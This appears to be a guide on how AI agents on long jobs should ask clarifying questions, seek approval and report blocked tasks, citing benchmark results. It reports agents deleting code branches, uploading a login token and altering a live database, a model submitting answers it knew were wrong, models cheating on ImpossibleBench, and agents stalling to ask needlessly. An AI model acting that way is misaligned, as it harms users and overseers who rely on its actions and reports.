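| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Add the missing detail |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Test every login before the run |
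| To get approval before acting | 11% | List the actions that need approval |

The first two columns come from Anthropic, and the suggestions in the third follow from the reasons. Testing the logins is the easiest suggestion, and it matters most for a run that starts in the evening, because a missing password could waste the night.

### Scoring needless and missed questions

An agent that asks about everything would rarely miss a gap, so a fair test must also penalise needless questions. HiL-Bench does this with a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall. Trinh and colleagues define precision as the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall as the share of the gaps that it asks about. The score uses the same formula that BAGEN uses for warnings of failure, so a low value for either measure lowers the score.

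If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions that cover four of them, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The simulated colleague in the test answers only questions aimed at a specific gap, so "Can you tell me more about the requirements?" gets no answer.

| Model, database tasks | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% |
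| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% |

The tasks had about four gaps each. GPT-5.3-Codex mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions without detecting a gap, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions that often missed the gaps. On software tasks, all of these models found fewer than 40% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill gaps with a confident best guess.

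Ask-F1 is useful for comparing agents, but it isn't a rule for deciding whether to ask. On the task with five gaps, an agent that asks ten questions and covers all five gaps scores 67%, while one that asks four good questions and covers four gaps scores 89%. The second agent is nevertheless certain to fail, because every task in HiL-Bench requires all the answers. A requester who cares most about a correct result should prefer the first.

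Newer models do much better on Trinh and colleagues' benchmark. On the December 2026 leaderboard, for example, the pass rate for OpenAI's models rose from 10% with GPT-5.4 to 65% with GPT-6 Astra. Pass rates don't measure how many needless questions an agent asked.

Training can make a model better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 points for a question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Its questions and pass rate both improved, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Even without the bonus, asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold suits users who have time to answer questions better than busy ones.

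Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method gives a model one reward for asking when a query is ambiguous and another for asking a question whose answer makes the correct result more likely.

With the newest models, a requester may also have to say when the agent should not ask questions. OpenAI warns in its guidance that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

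### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues tested agents limited to one, two or three questions. They scored the user's effort as one point per question, plus up to one point if the question was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. For example, a clear question whose answer is already in the ledger might score 2.0, and an equally clear one that only the requester can answer might score 1.2. When human judges compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched the scores 75% of the time.

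In customer service, agents required 36% to 73% less attention under the limits and still earned 86% to 94% of the reward they earned when they could ask freely. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model in the study.

The researchers then had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the evidence so far. This reduced demands on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Checking without the record made things worse. On a long run, compaction can remove an earlier answer from the context, so the agent should write every answer in its log and look there before asking again.

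These were short conversations with simulated users about things like orders and flights, so the best limit for a two-day job may be higher than three. A limit also makes an agent more likely to pack several questions into one message, which was the most common fault in LHAW. To prevent this, the requester can ask for one decision per question, with the options and a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues did not count confirmations required by the service's rules towards the limit, and a task specification should likewise exempt requests to approve a dangerous action.

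### Rules for the quarterly report

| Situation | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Before work starts | "Read the specification, the revenue policy and the structure of the ledger, and change nothing. Then ask up to three questions, one at a time, starting with the one whose answer would change the most work." |
| A question during the run | "Ask it, then continue with work that does not depend on the answer. After 20 minutes without a reply, make an assumption if we could undo it in ten minutes. Otherwise, treat that part as blocked." |
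| An assumption | "Record what was unclear, what you chose, what else it could have meant and which figures depend on it." |
| An action that needs approval | "Do not delete files you did not create, or share the report outside the project folder, until I approve that specific action." |
| A blocked task | "If you cannot meet a criterion, say so in a blocked report. Do not present a substitute as finished work." |

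The first rule lets the agent explore before it asks, because in HiL-Bench an agent with only the task description found far fewer gaps than one that could explore. The order of the questions follows Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable*, which suggests having the agent interview the user and "prioritize questions where my answer would change the architecture".

Some products already support the second rule. OpenAI says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate. The specification should also say whether time spent waiting for a reply counts towards the two-hour limit.

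Instructions need to be firmer when nobody is watching the run. Anthropic suggests telling the agent that the user can't answer, that it should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and that it should end its turn only when it has finished or needs something only the user can provide. Otherwise, the agent may stop in the evening to ask "Shall I continue?" and do nothing until morning.

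Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers two opposite defaults for unclear requests. Under one, the agent infers the most useful action and proceeds, while under the other it gives information and changes nothing. A single job can need both, for example the first for drafting tables and the second for any work involving live records.

### Actions that need approval

An agent should ask for approval when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Anthropic logs incidents inside the company in which agents took too much initiative. One agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

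In Anthropic's study of agents in use, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that needs approval for each irreversible action would ask about four times in 500 actions. The rate will be higher for an agent whose job is sending emails to customers.

Approval becomes a weaker safeguard when an agent asks for it too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

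Anthropic was announcing the classifier as a product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. The decline over a session is still a good reason to limit requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when they have a real decision to make.

A useful approval request states the exact action, what it affects, whether anyone can undo it and what the agent will do if the answer is no. For example, "Delete 214 files in /old, including 31 with no other copy?" gives the requester details to judge that "Run clean-up script?" leaves out. The software should also block the action until the requester approves it.

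### Reporting a blocked task

An agent sometimes submits its work despite signs that it is stuck. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures on database tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6, with no way to ask for help, had pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In nine of them, it submitted an answer even though it had clear evidence that the answer was wrong. When it could ask a simulated colleague, the figure was eight of 20.

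The agent needs an acceptable way to finish without succeeding. In ImpossibleBench, giving GPT-5 the option to hand a problem to a person sharply reduced its cheating on the larger tasks, though the effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. The specification can provide the same option by defining "blocked" as a valid status, separate from "complete" and from running out of money.

| Part of the blocked report | Example |
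|---|---|
| Obstacle | One subsidiary began invoicing in euros in May, and the revenue policy gives no exchange rate |
| What the agent tried | Searched the policy, the ledger notes and last year's report; found two rates in use |
| Why it did not choose | The two rates give totals that differ by $90,000 |
| Decision needed | The finance director should choose the monthly average rate or the rate on each invoice date |
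| Finished work | Six of seven regions, with totals that match the ledger |
| Next step | About ten minutes to finish the report after an answer |

More money or time would not help here, so the agent asks for a decision in its report and includes enough information for the finance director to answer without opening the ledger. An agent that can't name the missing decision or show what it tried may have stopped too early, and the requester can send it back to work.

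When one part of a task is blocked, the agent can still complete the others. If it lacks the exchange rate for one region, for example, it can finish the other regions, but it should not calculate a company total with a guessed rate and leave the warning in a separate file.

### Whether anyone will read the assumptions

One objection to assumption logs is that nobody reads them. A two-day run could produce 60 entries, most of them about file names and chart colours, and only one about the exchange rate, which matters most. A reviewer who reads ten entries at random has a one in six chance of seeing it. None of these studies tested how carefully people read such logs, but the objection is plausible given that testers approved dangerous commands.

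The requester can ask for a list of at most five assumptions at the top of the result, ordered by how much damage each would do if wrong. Each assumption should also appear beside the figures it affects, for example "$4.2 million, using the monthly average euro rate", so that a board member who never opens the log can still see it. The full log is still useful for tracing a mistake later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests a similar approach to ambiguous questions, letting the model present two or three interpretations with clearly labelled assumptions.

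For a long job, the agent should send its first list once it has a plan and before it does most of the work, when a correction still requires little rework. Claude Code usually reported an outdated instruction file only after it had written new code to match it.

A more serious problem is that an agent can record only the choices it notices making, so even a short list that everyone reads may be incomplete. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 35% of the gaps in software tasks. It may have noticed others without asking, but an agent that never considers the financial year will not record an assumption about it. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that the agent made no assumptions. The requester can partly address this by naming a few choices that the agent must always report, even when it sees no doubt about them, such as the dates of the quarter, the definition of revenue and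 the exchange rate.
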